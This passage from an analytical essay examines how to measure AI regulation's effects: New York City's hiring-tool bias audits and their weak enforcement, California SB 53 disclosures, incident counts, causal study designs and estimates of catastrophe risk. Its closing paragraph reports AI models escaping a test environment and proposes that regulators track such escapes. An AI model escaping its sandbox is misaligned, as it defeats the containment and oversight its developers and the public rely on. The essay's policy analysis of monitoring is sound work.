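*Auditing the Audits*, a larger study by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), covered all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. The two findings are closer than they look because each audit contains many ratios. For example, if each audit has 20 ratios, and each ratio has an independent 3.5% chance of being below 0.8, about half of audits will include at least one low ratio.

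Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the calculation left them out. Gerchick and colleagues therefore worked out how far the true selection rate for a group could be from the published one:

lowest rate = selected ÷ (applicants + missing)

highest rate = (selected + missing) ÷ (applicants + missing)

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 45 women advance. The published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9. But another 50 applicants did not give their sex. If they were all women, the ratio including them could be anywhere from 0.6, if none advanced (45/150, or 30%, against 50% for men), to about 1.27, if all did. The published 0.9 is therefore compatible with serious bias against women or a clear advantage for them.

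On this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The share falls to 28% on the more realistic assumption that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others.

About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of records of actual applicants, and in some audits the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. The rules let employers pool their data, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

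The audits cannot show whether hiring tools became fairer over time. An employer must stop using a tool if its latest audit is more than a year old, but Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. The other employers may have dropped their tools, broken the law or posted new audits that the researchers did not find. Some of the new audits seemed to use data from the same period as the old ones. The reports also often omitted the tool's version, so a better ratio could result from fairer software, different applicants or a different choice of data.

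### The state comptroller's audit

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective".

The comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's hotline. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department had received very few complaints, but this is weak evidence of compliance when most complaints don't reach it.

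The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, including doubts about auditors' independence and the data they used. The department had not followed its own procedures for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

These 17 problems cannot be used to estimate a breach rate for New York employers, because the department chose the 32 companies from Cornell and ACLU lists of employers that had published audits. Those companies were some of the most visibly compliant employers in the city, and the worst breaches are probably among employers that published nothing.

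The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations fully and one partly. But it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to create a process for finding violations without them. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while the comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement. Timko and Schmidt, who report the comptroller's conclusion, work for DCI, a consultancy that sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

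The department's capacity has since grown. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decisions one of his early priorities. If fines rise in 2027, the most likely reason will be that the department is looking harder for violations, not that employers are behaving worse.

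Someone who wants less regulation could fairly say that employers paid for audits from which job seekers learned almost nothing, while a civil liberties group could blame the law's weak drafting. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive and a standard format for audits, which would make the results much easier to compare. An archive alone would not solve null compliance, so the city could also require every large employer to declare whether it uses a covered tool, and check a sample of those that say no.

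### Disclosure duties elsewhere

New York's experience matters for other AI rules because many of them also rely on disclosure. *A systematic review of regulatory strategies and transparency mandates in AI regulation* (Sloane and Wüllhorst, 2025) examined 129 proposed or enacted rules in Europe, the United States and Canada. It found that lawmakers treat transparency as a central way to reduce harm, through measures such as audits, inventories and red-teaming. But it describes research on how to comply with AI regulation as "nascent".

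California's SB 53 avoids part of New York's problem, because it is fairly clear which large developers it covers. However, the effect of its transparency reports will be hard to measure. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that a developer can include the required information in a system card or model card, which many developers already published. A published report is therefore weak evidence that the law changed anything. A better test would be to compare the report with what the same developer published before the law, especially on catastrophic risk and the role of outside testers.

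The public knows even less about safety incidents under SB 53, because the law exempts developers' reports from the California Public Records Act (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*). The state's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised totals every year from 2027 (McGuireWoods, 2025). Confidentiality may make developers more candid, but anonymised totals will not show which developers improved.

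Public registers of government algorithms have a similar weakness. New York City's annual list included a record number of tools in March 2026 (City & State, 2026), but agencies report their own tools. As with the federal inventories, the increase could reflect wider use, fuller reporting or both. An auditor could find out by comparing the list with the software purchases of randomly chosen agencies. Even a complete register would show only which tools an agency uses, not whether disclosing them leads the agency to treat people better.

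### Why can't incident counts grade governance?

Counts of AI incidents seem to come closer to measuring harm. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) gives a record 362 reported incidents in 2025. It would be easy to take this as proof that governance is failing, but the number of reports depends on at least three things:

reports = amount of use × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

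Good governance should mainly reduce the second, but the other two can change a lot in a year. Stanford HAI also finds that generative AI reached 53% adoption within three years, faster than the internet or the personal computer.

The invented figures below show how a 46% rise in reports can hide an improvement.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 250 | 365 | +46% |
| Users | 500 million | 1 billion | +100% |
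| Reports per million users | 0.50 | 0.365 | −27% |

If reports rise by 46% while use doubles, reports per user fall by 27% (1.46 ÷ 2 = 0.73). If the database also goes from capturing 10% of incidents to capturing 20%, the true number of incidents falls from 2,500 to 1,825, and incidents per user fall by about 64%. Conversely, if journalists lost interest in AI and the share of incidents reported halved, a flat count would mean that incidents had doubled.

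The number of reported incidents can be a misleading measure of a law that requires companies to disclose them. If the law works, the number will rise, at least at first, and if companies ignore it, the number will stay the same.

Dividing incidents by the number of users is wrong for deepfakes, whose victims may never have used AI, and for software agents, since one person can run hundreds. If incidents per user fall by a quarter while the number of users doubles, the technology is safer to use, but more people are harmed. The rate is useful to someone deciding whether to use a product, but a government planning help for victims needs the total number of incidents.

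Counting incidents also gives an embarrassing chatbot answer the same weight as a death. A more useful database would grade each incident by severity, record who was harmed and how the report arrived, and track some types of incident that are hard to hide. Deaths and large financial losses, for example, leave records whether or not a company reports them, although investigators may still miss AI's role.

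### Which studies could show cause and effect?

Even a perfect incident rate would not show why it changed. For that, researchers need an estimate of the counterfactual.

| Study | Data it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compare states that adopt a law at different times | The same measure of conduct or harm in every state, starting well before the first law | Companies may change their products nationwide |
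| Audit products before and after a law | Repeated tests of the same products with the same method, published whatever the result | Something else may have changed at the same time |
| Inspect companies at random | A full list of covered companies and the power to see their records | It shows the effect of inspections, not of the whole law |

Researchers can estimate a law's effect by subtracting the change in states without the law from the change in states with it. They could measure hiring discrimination by sending employers fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race. Suppose that employers in one state call back white applicants 6 percentage points more often than equally qualified Black applicants. After the state passes an audit law, the gap falls to 3 points. In a similar state without such a law, the gap falls from 6 points to 5. The law is therefore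 estimated to have reduced the gap by 2 points, because it would probably have fallen by 1 point anyway.

This estimate is credible only if the gap followed similar trends in both states before the law. It would be too low if one state's rules led employers to fix their software everywhere. But the company that stopped using automated tools only for New York jobs shows that employers sometimes treat one place differently. This method may suit state laws on companion chatbots, since many states passed them in 2026 and others may follow. Researchers could use test accounts to check how chatbots respond to a teenager in distress, starting in states that have not yet passed one of these laws.

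The method is much less useful for frontier AI. A handful of developers release the same models across the country, so researchers have no state unaffected by SB 53 to use as a comparison. They could instead compare developers just above and just below the law's revenue threshold, but there are too few for a reliable result.

Audits before and after a law are more practical in that case. A duty to disclose training data would be a good place to start, because the Foundation Model Transparency Index provides a baseline. Researchers would need to apply the same indicators to documents from before and after the duty began. Scoring developers not covered by the duty would help separate the duty's effect from a wider trend.

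Random inspections would help most with laws like New York's. If the city inspected 100 randomly chosen companies using tools the law covers and found that 30 were breaking the law, the true violation rate would probably be between 21% and 39%. Such a sample would be far more informative than the 32 reviews the city did. A year later, inspectors could return to the same companies and visit a new random sample. If 10% of the first group and 28% of the new one were breaking the law, the inspections would probably have caused much of the difference.

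The city could also run a cheap experiment by sending a clear explanation of the law to half of its large employers, chosen at random. If many more of them then published audits, ignorance of the law would partly explain the low numbers. If nothing changed, the city would have more reason to look at employers' incentives or the definition of a covered tool.

### How can anyone measure a catastrophe that has not happened?

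None of these methods can directly show whether a law prevents rare disasters. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe was 2% a year before a new law, which either halved it or had no effect. After ten years without a catastrophe, someone who initially thought these two outcomes equally likely should be only about 53% confident that the law worked. It would take about 150 years without a catastrophe to rule out an annual risk of 2% at the usual 95% confidence level, and by then the technology would be very different.

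Researchers can learn faster by studying the steps that would have to go wrong. Suppose someone makes a serious attempt to misuse a model in one year out of five, safeguards fail against 20% of such attempts, and 5% of those failures lead to disaster:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.002, or 1 in 500 a year

If better safeguards fail only 5% of the time, the risk falls to 1 in 2,000. Nobody could see that improvement in the record of disasters, but testers could detect the drop in the failure rate by running a hundred or so simulated attacks before and after the safeguards improve.

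The calculation has two weak points. First, the other two numbers are guesses, and people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe will choose much lower ones. They can still accept the failure rate as a measure of how well a developer's safeguards work, even if they think there is little to guard against. Second, adding safeguards may help less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. Two safeguards that each stop 90% of attacks will together let through 1 attack in 100 if they fail independently, but 1 in 10 if the same attacks get past both.

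Near misses are another kind of evidence. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026, which revealed a weakness without causing a catastrophe. Regulators could track how often such escapes happen, how long developers take to notice them and whether the same fault recurs. But these counts, like other incident data, will be higher for a developer that runs more tests and monitors them closely. Regulators would also need the number of test runs and some way to check whether developers had missed any escapes, such as staging one and seeing whether they notice.
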